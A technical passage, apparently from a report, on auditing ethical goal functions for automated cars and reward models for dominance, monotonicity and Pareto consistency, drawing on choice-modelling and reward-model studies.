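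The more dominated manoeuvres there are, the more likely the car is to choose one. If one manoeuvre dominates ten others and each of the ten scores 1 lower, the car takes one of the ten 79% of the time. This happens because the car's choices copy the logit model's randomness, so the car makes the kind of errors that people in the survey made.

### Dominance tests for respondents

Analysts also give survey respondents dominance tests, which are questions where one option dominates the other, so anyone who reads carefully should pick the dominant one. Questions with a dominant option also get into surveys by accident. Bliemer and colleagues counted all possible questions with two options and four attributes of four levels each, and found that 30% contain a dominant option. With six four-level attributes, the share is 12%.

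Failure rates on dominance tests vary widely. In a health survey for *Is the value of a life or life-year saved context specific?*, 8 of 274 respondents (2.9%) chose the dominated option. One of them picked the more expensive of two programmes because it "costs less". The researchers concluded from such explanations that these respondents were careless rather than irrational. In *Effects of financial incentives on motivating physical activity among older adults*, a survey on walking programmes, 19.8% of respondents failed.

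Someone who clicks at random between two options passes a test question half the time. If random clicking explained all the failures in the walking survey, about as many random clickers would have passed as failed, and those who passed would make up a quarter of the 802 people left after the researchers excluded those who failed. A single test question therefore can't remove all the random clickers from a sample, but its failure rate gives a rough idea of how much noise there is.

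Researchers disagree about whether to exclude people who choose a dominated option. Those who ran the walking survey feared that such answers might be invalid. In *Understanding rational non-adherence to medications*, 91% of 161 respondents passed the dominance test. The researchers fitted the model without the others, found no difference in the estimates, and kept everyone. They also note that random utility theory, the basis of the logit model, allows for occasional dominated choices. In *Preferences for working in rural clinics among trainee health professionals in Uganda*, between 3% and 8% of each group of students chose a dominated scenario. The researchers kept them too, because such answers may follow a legitimate decision rule.

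The dispute depends partly on the kind of error. Random errors add noise to the estimates, and removing the people who made them may gain little or even do harm, while systematic errors bias the weights. A single wrong choice doesn't show which kind of error it was. Asking respondents for their reason helps, and letting them try again might too. For *Preferences for Subtyping Primary Aldosteronism*, a survey on hormone testing, researchers told people who failed what their choice meant, swapped the positions of the two options, and let them try again. Everyone then went on to the main questions. But *Guidance or Misdirection?* cites evidence that training questions and similar aids can change the measured preferences as well as the noise.

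In a moral survey, excluding respondents who fail a dominance test can also remove real disagreement, because an option is dominated only if the analyst has the direction of every attribute right. Suppose the test question includes the victim's age, and a respondent believes that the death of an adult with dependants is worse than the death of a child. Excluding that person makes the remaining sample appear to confirm the order the analyst assumed. A fair test question should vary only attributes whose direction nobody disputes, and analysts should report the weights with and without the respondents who failed.

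Analysts usually remove the test question before fitting. People pick the dominant option far more reliably than a logit model fitted to harder questions would predict. Bliemer and colleagues describe an earlier study that let the scale, the common factor multiplying all the utilities, differ between questions. The scale was much larger for the question with a dominant option. In their own simulations and survey data, leaving such questions in could bias the estimates, mainly the scale. They propose a model that adjusts each question's scale by how close the question comes to having a dominant option. An error in scale alone wouldn't affect a machine that maximises the score, since multiplying every weight by 2 changes neither the order of the options nor the trade-off ratios. A machine that samples its choices would make fewer mistakes with the larger scale.

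### Lotteries over outcomes

The outcomes of a car's actions are rarely certain, so choosing between actions means comparing lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with their probabilities. Suppose braking carries a 10% chance of at least a minor injury and a 1% chance of death, and swerving carries chances of 20% and 2%. Braking is less likely to cause harm at or above each of these levels. In general, one lottery has first-order stochastic dominance over another if, for every level of harm, it is no more likely to cause that level or worse, and for at least one level it is less likely.

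Averaging a monotone score respects this kind of dominance. Let U₀ ≥ U₁ ≥ U₂ ≥ U₃ be the scores of four levels of harm, and let T₁, T₂ and T₃ be the probabilities of reaching at least levels 1, 2 and 3. The average score is then

E[U] = U₀ − (U₀ − U₁)·T₁ − (U₁ − U₂)·T₂ − (U₂ − U₃)·T₃

None of the brackets is negative, so lowering any T can only raise the average or leave it the same.

When outcomes have several attributes, comparing the attributes one at a time is not enough to establish that one lottery dominates another. For example, an even chance of "injury and damage" or "neither" gives each attribute the same probabilities as an even chance of "injury alone" or "damage alone", but a function with an interaction term can score one lottery much higher than the other. One lottery dominates another in the full sense if shifting probability from outcomes to ones they dominate turns the first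 lottery into the second. Such a shift cannot raise the average of a monotone score.

People don't always choose as if they averaged scores. Kashaev and Aguiar (2021), in *Random Rank-Dependent Expected Utility*, tested this on 4,099 choices between lotteries from an online experiment and rejected expected utility. One common departure is to give small probabilities too much weight. To fit such choices, an analyst might replace each probability p with a weight w(p), but the simplest way of doing so breaks dominance.

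For example, the weighting function w(p) = √p inflates small probabilities. An action that certainly leads to an outcome with score −10 gets −10. Another action leads to −10 or −9 with equal chances, so it is never worse and half the time better. But it gets 0.71·(−10) + 0.71·(−9), or about −13.4, so the machine rejects it. The two weights add up to 1.41, and dividing them by their sum fixes this example but not the general problem. With the divided weights, a 2% chance of −10 (and otherwise 0) scores −1.25, while a 1% chance of −10 and a 1% chance of −9.9 (and otherwise 0) scores −1.67, although the second lottery is better. An action's score therefore falls as the car's software divides similar injuries into more separate outcomes.

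Rank-dependent expected utility, which the economist John Quiggin proposed in 1982, avoids this by weighting cumulative probabilities. With the outcomes in order from worst to best, Kashaev and Aguiar write the value of a lottery as the sum over k of

[φ(p₁ + … + pₖ) − φ(p₁ + … + pₖ₋₁)]·u(xₖ)

where φ rises from 0 to 1. With φ(p) = √p, the lottery over −10 and −9 gets 0.71·(−10) + 0.29·(−9), or −9.7, which correctly beats a certain −10. Kashaev and Aguiar note that the model respects stochastic dominance under mild monotonicity conditions. Chiefly, φ must never fall, and an analyst who estimates φ from data has to check or enforce this. Even then, passing the dominance check doesn't settle whether a car should share people's exaggerated fear of small risks.

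### Giving one attribute priority

Dominance does not rank two actions when one is worse on injury and the other is worse on property damage. A society might still insist that injury comes first, and this requirement can be weak or strong.

The weaker form, pairwise monotonicity, requires that adding a unit of injury lower the score at least as much as adding a unit of damage. This requirement can apply at every starting point, or only where the two attributes start at the same level. For a plain weighted sum, checking either version means comparing two weights. The toy function from the survey of two questions passes because its injury weight is larger.

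The weakness of pairwise monotonicity is that it depends on the choice of units. If the analyst splits each level of damage into three smaller ones, each new level gets a third of the weight and the requirement becomes easier to meet, although the function ranks everything as before. Pairwise monotonicity makes most sense for attributes with a natural common unit, such as the number of people killed and the number of people injured.

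The stronger form is a lexical rule, named after the way a dictionary orders words. The machine compares options by injury first, and by damage only to break a tie. The toy function fails this requirement.

A weighted sum can imitate a lexical rule if every attribute has only a few levels and the smallest step on the leading attribute exceeds the combined range of all the attributes below it. In the critical table, the step from severe injury to death is 1.15. Legality and environmental damage have ranges of 1.87 and 1.09, so the step would have to exceed 2.96 to ensure that these two attributes never lead the car to accept a death in place of a severe injury. If damage has no upper limit, no finite weight is large enough. Lattice networks, a type of neural network, can enforce some forms of priority through their structure.

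The function that Gros and colleagues built first applies a lexical rule, which gives one group of harms absolute priority over another. This works when outcomes are certain. With probabilities, a strict rule would let a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of severe injury justify any amount of destruction. Since two predicted probabilities are hardly ever exactly equal, the car would also almost never consider anything but the higher-priority group.

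Fixing this by ignoring small differences can produce a cycle in the car's preferences. This can happen if the car treats risks of severe injury as equal when they differ by less than one percentage point, and then picks the action with less damage.

| | Risk of severe injury | Damage level |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0% | 3 |
| Action 2 | 0.8% | 2 |
| Action 3 | 1.6% | 1 |

Action 2 beats action 1 on damage, action 3 beats action 2 on damage, and action 1 beats action 3 on risk. These preferences form a cycle, so no score can reproduce them, and the car's choice would depend on the order in which it compared the actions. Fixed risk bands, such as 0–1% and 1–2%, remove the cycle, but a risk of 1.01% counts as a whole band worse than one of 0.99%.

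### When people vote on the options

A goal function usually combines many people's views, and dominance has a counterpart here too. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used 18 million comparisons by 1.3 million visitors to Moral Machine, a website that asks whom an automated car should spare. They learned a model of each visitor's preferences and combined these models into a summary model. When the car faces a dilemma, the summary model implies how many voters would rank the options in each possible order, and a voting rule picks the winner.

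Noothigattu and colleagues introduce swap-dominance to avoid choosing a voting rule. Option a swap-dominates option b if every ranking with a above b is at least as common as the same ranking with a and b exchanged. For example, suppose the exponentials of three options' scores are 3, 2 and 1. Under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the logit formula from single choices to whole rankings, the rankings have the following shares.

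| Ranking with a above b | Share | With a and b exchanged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 33% | b, a, c | 25% |
| a, c, b | 17% | b, c, a | 8% |
| c, a, b | 10% | c, b, a | 7% |

The left-hand share is larger in every row, so a swap-dominates b. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that in this model, the option with the highest score wins or ties for first under any voting rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for rising in someone's ranking. Most familiar voting rules meet these conditions, so the car can choose the option with the highest score without holding an election.

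But swap-dominance concerns votes, not harms. If votes followed the fitted weights from the critical table, action Q would swap-dominate action P, and all these rules would elect Q, which is worse on both counts. The theorem also takes the summary model as given, so it does not guarantee that the model preserves a preference every voter shares.

Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers a to b, a must score higher. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove that the standard way of fitting reward models can violate this requirement. Their result covers linear rewards, which are weighted sums of an answer's features, and a wide class of convex loss functions, including the one used for the Bradley–Terry model. It holds even if every voter supplies a complete ranking.

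Their proof uses six options, but *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that four are enough. The numbers below are a new example of the same type. Two thirds of the voters weight the two features by 1 and 3, and one third weight them by −1 and 0. The last column gives the scores from the best Bradley–Terry fit to all the voters' comparisons, which has weights of about 0.33 and 0.21.

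| Option | Features | Majority's score | Minority's score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.87 |
| b | 1, 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.54 |
| c | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d | −0.01, 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.001 |

Everyone prefers d to c, but the fitted reward ranks c above d. The voters disagree on the other five pairs, and those disagreements largely determine the weights. Because c and d are so similar, misordering them adds almost nothing to the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy compare this to a limited budget, with the largest shares going to frequent comparisons and comparisons between very different options.

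Hollender and Kraiczy also let the voters stand for principles instead of people. One "voter" prefers the more helpful answer and another the less toxic one. A Pareto failure then means that a less helpful, more toxic answer gets the higher reward, which violates dominance between attributes.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure can still occur when the reward is more flexible, even with polynomials of any fixed degree or small neural networks of any fixed width. Their counterexamples need more options as the model grows (112 for a polynomial of degree 10), so the theorem doesn't show that a large network will fail on a given dataset. However, a Bradley–Terry model that can give every option any score does satisfy Pareto optimality. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of the field, compares that unrestricted model to the Borda rule, in which voters award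 points by rank, and attributes some failures to restricting the reward.

In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) used real preference data from the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator, in which each member of a five-person group ranked four statements. A linear Bradley–Terry reward reversed 2.24% of the pairs on which a group agreed unanimously. Their method, which penalises reversals during fitting, reduced this to 0.44%. Both figures are for the comparisons used for fitting, so they don't show how either reward would do on new statements. Unanimity among five people is also weak evidence of a preference that everyone shares, since five people choosing at random would agree on one pair in 16.

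Ge and colleagues prevent the failures by filling the ranking from the top, at each position choosing the option with the most majority wins among those that a linear reward could place there without reversing a unanimous preference. This requires every voter's own ranking to fit some linear reward. (Nasipuri and colleagues point out an incorrect value in Ge and colleagues' proof of the original failure, but say that it can be corrected.) Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual fitting but change the data. Under further assumptions, they recover Pareto optimality for linear rewards if the vectors between compared options have equal length and are spread evenly over all directions. Ordinary datasets don't look like that, but developers could move closer to it by choosing or reweighting comparisons.

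The fitted weights in the example equal 0.07 times the majority's weights minus 0.26 times the minority's, so the reward counts the minority's preferences against an option. When the principles are few and known, a developer can use the more direct method of scoring each one separately and adding the scores with multipliers that can't be negative and aren't all zero. An answer that is worse than another on every principle then can't score higher overall.

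## How often learned choice models fail the checks, and what training penalties change

An auditor can test a neural network, which has no table of weights to read, by changing one attribute of an option, running the model again and seeing whether the output rises or falls. This requires only access to the model's predictions.

### The perturbation audit

*Embedding Foundation Model Predictions in Discrete-Choice Models with Structural Guarantees* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this test for any model that turns the attributes of several options into choice probabilities. The auditor takes a case held out from training and raises the cost of one option by 1% of the range of costs in the data, keeping everything else the same. The model passes the check if its probability of choosing that option falls. The auditor repeats the check for each option in each test case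 and reports the share of checks passed.

In an ethical goal function, harm takes the place of cost. Suppose a network gives a manoeuvre that results in a minor injury a 42% chance of being preferred. When the auditor changes "minor" to "severe", that probability should drop. If it rises to 45%, the network fails the monotonicity check in this case.

A step of 1% suits prices and travel times but not yes/no attributes. When Wang and colleagues tried it on those, some differences were too small for the computer's number format and rounded to zero, so they switched the attribute between 0 and 1 instead. Levels of harm likewise need a step of one whole level. Small steps can also mislead for prices. A choice experiment usually shows only a few prices, so participants won't have seen a price 1% higher, and it makes sense to test the step to the next surveyed price as well.

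The same method gives trade-off ratios. The auditor raises travel time slightly, then cost, and divides the first change in probability by the second. The result is how much money saving an hour is worth to the traveller. This ratio should be positive, and it turns negative if one of the two changes has the wrong sign. If both have the wrong sign, the ratio is still positive, so the auditor should check each change before dividing.

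### Reading a pass rate

A pass rate counts every failure equally, whether a probability rises from 30% to 30.1% or from 20% to 80%, and whether the harm is scratched paint or a death. Developers of reward models face a similar problem with ranking accuracy, the share of answer pairs that a model puts in the right order. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that this measure treats all wrong orderings as equally harmful, although some do no damage when developers train a chatbot on the reward, and a few even help. Measures that weight errors by their effect on training usually predict the chatbot's performance better, but the correlation can still be weak. An auditor of a goal function can list the failures by size and by the worst harm involved.

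The rate also applies to only one attribute at a time. If a function passes the check for each of six harms in 96% of cases, and the failures are independent, it passes all six checks in only 78% of cases.

A model that passes on all 2,000 randomly drawn test cases could still fail on up to about 0.15% of cases drawn the same way (the upper 95% limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases). The pass rate sets no limit on failures in cases unlike the test data. Like accuracy, it is also weak evidence of how the model handles deaths if few test cases include one.

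Moral surveys are easier to check exhaustively because their attributes usually have only a few levels. With six four-level attributes, the auditor can test every step, as with a parametric model. If the network reads both options together, each of the 18,432 steps must be tested against all 4,096 possible rivals, or about 75 million comparisons, which is manageable for a small network. Prices, times and free text can't be tested this way because their possible values can't all be listed.

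### Two foundation models that fail on price

Wang and colleagues audited two tabular foundation models, TabPFN and Mitra, which are large networks pretrained on artificial tables of data. To predict choices in a new survey, these models take the survey's training rows as input along with the new case, much as a chatbot takes examples in a prompt. Their weights do not change in the process.

The audit covers three datasets of travel or shopping choices. The first has 10,719 Swiss choices between the train, the car and Swissmetro, a proposed railway. The second has 81,086 trips in London. The third has 6,362 choices that 728 people made between three wearable devices, which differed in price, functions and security labelling.

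On the wearables data, both foundation models predicted about 67% of choices correctly, compared with 62.8% for a multinomial logit. But TabPFN responded to a price increase in the right direction in only 40.8% of cases, and Mitra in 45.6%. A model that responded at random would pass about half of these tests. On the Swiss data, TabPFN passed 96.4% of the tests. The logit passed every test because Wang and colleagues had forced its cost weights to be negative.

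The trade-off ratios also failed. The logit implied that people would pay about 42 dollars more for a device with the extra functions and 15 dollars more for the security label. TabPFN's figures were −10.50 and −8.80 dollars, which would mean that buyers needed compensation to accept a better product. The likely cause is a price slope with the wrong sign, because dividing by it reverses the sign of the ratio. Mitra's figures were close to zero, some positive and some negative.

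To test whether errors in single cases cancel out across a whole market, Wang and colleagues raised the price of one option at a time by 10% and added up the predicted choices. They did this for 14 combinations of model, dataset and option. In 4 of the 14, the foundation model predicted that the more expensive option would gain customers. In London, for example, Mitra predicted that more people would drive if driving cost more. The largest error was for the first wearable device, where TabPFN predicted a gain of 4.4 percentage points and the logit predicted a loss of 4.8.

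Nobody actually raised these prices, so the verdict depends on the assumption that demand falls when prices rise. This is reasonable for wearables, although some buyers take a high price as a sign of quality. The equivalent assumption for injuries, that more of them is worse, is safer because people don't take injuries as a sign of quality. Wang and colleagues also fitted each foundation model only once for the audit, so the pass rates have no error margins.

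Part of the accuracy advantage came from training and testing on the same people. In the main Swiss comparison, every test choice came from someone whose other choices were in the training data, and Mitra beat the logit by 14 points. For people who were not in the training data, the lead was 5 points. A car's goal function would mostly have to evaluate cases that no survey participant saw, so the 5-point lead is the fairer figure.

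A smaller fault was that the models gave some probability to unavailable options, on average 0.06% for TabPFN and 0.2% for Mitra. For a car, such an option might be a lane that a lorry already occupies. This is easy to fix by setting the probability to zero and rescaling the rest. The price response has no such quick fix, and Wang and colleagues propose an adapter that takes its price response from a logit model.

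### Penalties on artificial pairs

An older approach is to discourage violations during training. Haj Yahia, Mansour and Toledo (2023), in *Incorporating Domain Knowledge in Deep Neural Networks for Discrete Choice Models*, did this with artificial pairs of inputs. The two cases in a pair are identical except that one attribute, such as the cost of the train, is slightly higher in the second. During training, the network predicts choices for both, and if the probability moves the wrong way, a penalty goes into the loss that training tries to minimise. The penalty for one pair is

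max(0, −d · [p(x₂) − p(x₁)] / Δx)

Here p(x₁) and p(x₂) are the probabilities before and after the increase, and Δx is the size of the increase. The direction d is 1 if the probability should rise and −1 if it should fall.

The formula in the paper lacks the minus sign before d. Suppose a one-unit fare rise should lower the probability of choosing the train, but instead raises it from 0.40 to 0.43. With d = −1, the formula above gives a penalty of 0.03, while the paper's version gives zero and would penalise a fall to 0.37. The paper's version is also wrong for effects that should be positive. The results moved in the intended direction, so the error is probably only in the printed text, but anyone who copies the formula will train a network to violate monotonicity.

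Artificial pairs are convenient for moral data because they require only an expected direction of change, not answers from respondents. A developer can create thousands of pairs in which a severe injury becomes a death, including combinations that a survey never covered. Haj Yahia and colleagues point out that the pairs can also lie beyond the range of the data, so that the network learns the right direction there too.

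They tested the method on 7,778 choices from the Swissmetro survey, with 18 constraints. For each of the three modes, a longer travel time had to lower that mode's probability and raise the probabilities of the other two, and the same applied to cost. An ordinary network without penalties implied a negative value of time for 25% to 31% of travellers, depending on the mode. With penalties, the share dropped to between 0% and 0.1%. (Two wrong slopes give a positive ratio, so the original network may have had more errors than these shares suggest.)

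The penalties reduced accuracy only slightly on new data. The ordinary network's test accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.1%, and that of a second network, which computes each mode's utility separately, fell from 69.4% to 67.8%. Both were still more accurate than the logit, at 66.1%. The ordinary network's training accuracy fell much more, from 78.3% to 69.1%, so most of the training accuracy it lost had come from overfitting.

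The penalties corrected the signs of the slopes but not their sizes. In the second network, the average value of an hour in the car was 2,747 Swiss francs, although the median was 107. This value is a ratio of two slopes, and it becomes very large when the denominator is close to zero, which the penalty permits. In a moral function, the same fault would be an injury weight so small that the function would score almost any number of injuries as better than some property damage.

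### Six penalties in Chicago and London

Feng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Deep neural networks for choice analysis*, ran a larger set of tests and separated two standards that a plain pass rate mixes up. Their measure is the share of trips for which

ΔP / Δx < ε

where ΔP is the change in a mode's probability when its cost rises by Δx. For strong regularity, ε is zero in theory and a very small negative number in practice, so the probability has to fall. For weak regularity, ε is a very small positive number, and a probability that stays the same also passes. Monotonicity of a goal function corresponds to the weak standard.

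Feng and colleagues added the penalties to the usual training loss L:

L + λ · (sum of the penalties over all training trips)

The number λ sets the weight of the penalties. Feng and colleagues designed six penalties by applying each of two kinds of penalty to three sets of slopes, those of the choice probabilities, the utilities and the log-likelihood. A sum-based penalty adds up only the slopes with the wrong sign. A norm-based penalty, which is more common in computer science, adds up the squares of all slopes, including those with the right sign.

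A small example shows why this difference matters. Say that three trips have cost slopes of −0.05, −0.01 and +0.02, where only the last is wrong. The sum-based penalty is 0.02, all of it from the wrong slope. The norm-based penalty is 0.0025 + 0.0001 + 0.0004 = 0.0030, and more than 80% of it comes from the −0.05, which is correct. Training will therefore mostly flatten a slope that was fine. (The printed sum-based formula works only for slopes that should be negative, the only kind that Feng and colleagues constrained. For a slope that should be positive, it would reward violations unless the analyst reverses the sign.)

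The data came from travel surveys in Chicago and London. The large-sample test used 10,000 random trips from each city, 7,000 of them for training. In the small-sample test, the network trained on 800 trips. For the third test, Feng and colleagues sorted 10,000 trips by cost, trained on the cheapest 80% and tested on the other 20%. They sorted the Chicago trips by driving cost, so the networks trained on costs up to $11.41 and were tested on costs up to $48.24. They sorted the London trips by public transport fare and split them at £2.90.

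The table gives the strong regularity on test trips, averaged over ten trainings of each network. The two penalties in it are sum-based.

| Test | Network without penalty | Penalty on probabilities | Penalty on utilities | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large sample, Chicago | 0.888 | 0.990 | 0.982 | 0.998 |
| Large sample, London | 0.950 | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| Small sample, Chicago | 0.664 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.996 |
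| Small sample, London | 0.904 | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| Sorted by cost, Chicago | 0.317 | 0.857 | 0.923 | 0.984 |
| Sorted by cost, London | 0.185 | 0.968 | 0.979 | 0.980 |

In the large Chicago sample, the penalty on probabilities did not make predictions worse. Accuracy was 72.9% without it and 73.0% with it, and the log-likelihood improved slightly. Weak regularity rose from 0.922 to 0.999, so most of the 1% of cases that still failed strong regularity had flat responses rather than rising ones. All three norm-based penalties made regularity worse, with strong regularity between 0.706 and 0.857. With a very large λ, they flattened the curves until predicted choices hardly responded to cost.

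The small sample is closer in size to moral surveys such as the driving survey by Gros and colleagues. Without a penalty, about a third of the Chicago trips failed the strong test, and the result varied widely across the ten training runs (standard deviation 0.17). The penalty on probabilities removed most of these failures and improved the log-likelihood by 1.9%. With so little data, knowing the direction an effect should take makes up for some of the missing answers. In London, the same penalty worsened the log-likelihood, while the penalty on utilities improved it. The logit had the highest accuracy in both cities, so a developer with a few hundred choices may gain little from using a network.

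The sorted test produced the worst failures. In London, weak regularity without a penalty was 0.207, so for about 79% of the expensive trips, a higher fare raised the predicted use of public transport. The network's accuracy on these trips was 77.7%, almost the same as the logit's 78.0%, and its log-likelihood was clearly better. Someone comparing the models only on these measures would have chosen the network. The penalty on utilities repaired the slopes and raised accuracy to 79.4%, even though training applied it only to the cheaper trips. In Chicago, however, 7.7% of the expensive trips still failed the strong test.

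In the small Chicago sample, raising the penalty weight λ from 0.0001 to 0.1 improved both regularity and fit. For the penalty on utilities, raising λ further, from 0.1 to 100, increased regularity by another 2 points but worsened the log-likelihood by 4.8%. Feng and colleagues suggest that λ can also serve as a diagnostic, because a conflict between penalty and fit may mean that some people don't behave as the analyst assumed.

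That possibility is one reason they prefer soft constraints, which require regularity only of the population as a whole and accept that a few travellers may respond oddly to some prices. This is sensible for forecasting traffic. But a car that maximises a goal function acts on one case at a time, and regularity in most cases doesn't help the people in the 1% that fail.

### When a model passes by ignoring the cost

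Feng and colleagues also tested TasteNet, a hybrid in which a network sets the weights of a logit-style formula for each person. One can force a cost weight to have the right sign by replacing the network's output b with −max(0, −b), which leaves a negative b unchanged and turns a positive b into zero. In the large Chicago sample, this model scored a perfect 1.000 on weak regularity but 0.426 on strong regularity.

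The form of the constraint accounts for the difference. It rules out positive weights, so the 57% of trips that failed the strong test must have had a slope of almost exactly zero. Whenever the network produced a positive weight, the constraint set it to zero, and cost no longer affected the prediction for that traveller. With the same constraint, strong regularity was 0.248 in the sorted London test. With the exponential constraint from the parametric models, here −exp(−b), it was 0.982 in that test and 0.999 in the large Chicago sample.

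A goal function could pass a monotonicity check in the same way if its injury weight is zero for most victims. Injuring them more would never raise the score, but it wouldn't lower it either, so their injuries wouldn't affect the car's choices. The auditor should therefore report both the share of cases in which the score doesn't rise and the share in which it falls by some minimum amount, which is the one that matters for injuries and deaths.

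### From prices to moral choices

All of these pass rates come from travel and consumer data, so the numbers can't be applied to moral choices. TabPFN passed 40.8% of the price tests on one dataset and 96.4% on another, even though both were surveys about spending money. Smeele and colleagues included machine learning studies of any kind of choice in their review because they expected that nobody had yet developed such methods for moral choices.

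The cause of the failures does carry over to ethical goal functions. A flexible function can bend wherever the data are sparse or noisy, and moral surveys are often sparse exactly where the harms are greatest. The audit and the penalties also carry over, since they need only a list of attributes and the expected direction of each one's effect. But these directions are less certain than for prices, especially for attributes such as the victim's age.

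The largest moral dataset comes from the Moral Machine website. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) uses the 15.2 million of its dilemmas in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians to compare simple choice models with a neural network. The best of the initial choice models adds up a value for each character in a group, with penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. It has 22 parameters, while the network has more than 3,000. The network did badly on small samples but did better than the choice models on large ones, much like the networks for travel choices.

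Agrawal and colleagues compared the models by accuracy, by how well they separate the two answers, and by log-likelihood corrected for the number of parameters. None of these measures tests monotonicity, and nobody seems to have published a pass rate for a network trained on moral choices. An auditor could easily test this network by adding one person to the group on the left and seeing whether the predicted share of people who would save that group ever falls. For the choice model, the auditor would only need to look at the signs of the 20 character values.

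The network also needs a test for symmetry. The choice model gives a girl the same value on the left as on the right, but the network has separate inputs for the two sides, and Agrawal and colleagues did not require it to treat them alike. An auditor can mirror a dilemma by exchanging the groups, the car's lane and the crossing signals. If the network gave the group on the left a 70% chance of being saved before the exchange, it should give the group now on the left 30%. Any other answer means that a person's value depends on which side they stand on, and then an option can win even though another dominates it.

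Even a dataset of this size contains answers that no goal function should copy. In one dilemma, the car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, and swerving would kill a dog and three cats. More than 99% of the 649 people who answered chose to kill the four humans. The choice model predicted that a strong majority would save them, and the network predicted roughly the same, so Agrawal and colleagues suspect that the recorded answers are noise. A network that memorised these answers would score better on this question but would be a far worse guide for a car.

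Agrawal and colleagues therefore used the network to look for gaps in the choice model. Where the two models' predictions differed, the researchers looked for a missing feature, such as whether the groups differed in age or sex. Adding such features closed much of the gap in accuracy, and the result is still a formula whose weights anyone can read. Some of their findings would require a moral decision. For example, a society may not want its cars to imitate what they call "criminal dehumanization".

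### Severity tests for reward models and language models

*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) comes close to a monotonicity check for reward models, where raising a harm means rewriting text. It measures how often models correctly order pairs of responses by how severely they violate a safety guideline. A model trained for this purpose did best by a wide margin, mainly because its training data included extra examples that differed in severity. This is consistent with the results with artificial pairs in travel data. But the test pairs came from the same procedure as the training pairs, so the result gives little evidence about other kinds of harm.

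An auditor could also use the scenarios in *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) to test whether a model ever judges a more serious version of the same crime more leniently. *Machine Behavior* describes three types of crime at four levels of severity, from minor to critical, and combines these with four degrees of closeness between the observer and the wrongdoer, from stranger to family. Each combination of crime and closeness allows three comparisons between adjacent severity levels, for a total of 36.

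An average trend is weaker evidence than such steps. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that when language models rate a story as more harmful, they also tend to rate it more wrong and more deserving of punishment. But the stories differ in many other ways, and even a clear trend leaves room for many reversals. If two ratings follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8, they still put about one pair of stories in five in opposite orders.

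It is hard to hold everything else fixed when the options are described in stories. *CORDA* (2026) gave ten language models two dilemmas. In one, pulling a lever diverts a danger from five people to one, and every model pulled it in more than 90% of runs. In the other, a surgeon can save five patients by killing a healthy person for the organs, and most models let the five die. The surgeon's options differ in whether someone deliberately kills a person as well as in the number of deaths, and many people would answer as most of the models did. An auditor who counted only deaths would record that these models prefer five deaths to one. The comparison checks monotonicity only if both options involve deliberate killing or neither does.

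A model can also move in the right direction by the wrong amount. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) added a consequence to moral scenarios and compared how far people and language models changed their answers. Most models shifted in the same direction as people, but some of the larger ones shifted much further. In a scenario about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, learning that a ban would prevent harm shifted people's answers moderately but completely reversed some models' preferences. Mentioning "sleepless nights and anxiety" reversed the answers of some GPT-4 and Claude models. The GPT-4 models are several generations old, so current models may react differently. A monotonicity check would not have flagged any of these reversals if the direction was right.

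Finally, a reward model's score for a text can change even when the harm described stays the same. *Reward Auditor* (2025) altered prompts and answers and measured how confidently reward models still picked the better answer. The models were fairly robust to noise in the prompt, but their confidence dropped systematically when an answer changed in style but not in meaning. Rewriting a passage to describe a worse injury also changes its wording, so an auditor can't tell from a single pair of passages whether the injury or the wording changed the score.

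The remedy is to write several descriptions of each level. Suppose three descriptions of a minor injury score −0.8, −1.0 and −1.4, and three of a severe injury score −1.2, −1.7 and −2.0. The average falls from −1.07 to −1.63, as it should. But in one of the nine pairings the severe injury scores higher (−1.2 against −1.4), so a machine choosing between those two descriptions would choose the severe injury.

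## What each kind of model does outside its data

Fitting matches a goal function only to the cases in the survey. For all other cases, the score follows from the function's form, which the analyst usually chose for reasons unrelated to those cases, such as ease of estimation.

### Five models fitted to the same cases

Suppose a survey covers accidents that harm between 0 and 5 people, and the answers imply a score of about −1 per person harmed. Five kinds of model can fit these cases about equally well and still give different scores for larger accidents. The numbers below are invented.

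| Model | 5 people | 20 people | 30 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear formula | −5 | −20 | −30 |
| Level-coded weights | −5 | no score | no score |
| Tree ensemble | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| ReLU network | −4.7 | +2.8 | +7.8 |
| Saturating network | −4.6 | −9.6 | −10.0 |

The linear formula keeps the same slope outside its data, so it still ranks the accidents in the right order, though people may disagree about whether the twentieth victim should count as much as the first.

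The level-coded model has weights for 0 to 5 people but no weight for 20. If the software stops with an error, the developers will notice. If it skips the missing weight, an accident with 20 victims scores the same as one with none.

A tree ensemble, such as a random forest, sorts cases into groups using yes/no questions like "more than 4.5 people?" and gives every case in a group the same value. Training never produces a question that separates 5 people from 20, because no case in the data has more than 5. The ensemble passes the weak version of the monotonicity check, since its score never rises as the number of victims grows. But it gives 5 victims and 500 victims the same score, so a difference as small as a scratch on the road could determine which one scores higher.

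A ReLU network consists of units that output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the inputs plus an offset. Each unit's output stays at zero up to some point and then rises in a straight line. Adding up these outputs gives a function made of straight pieces, and the outermost pieces extend indefinitely.

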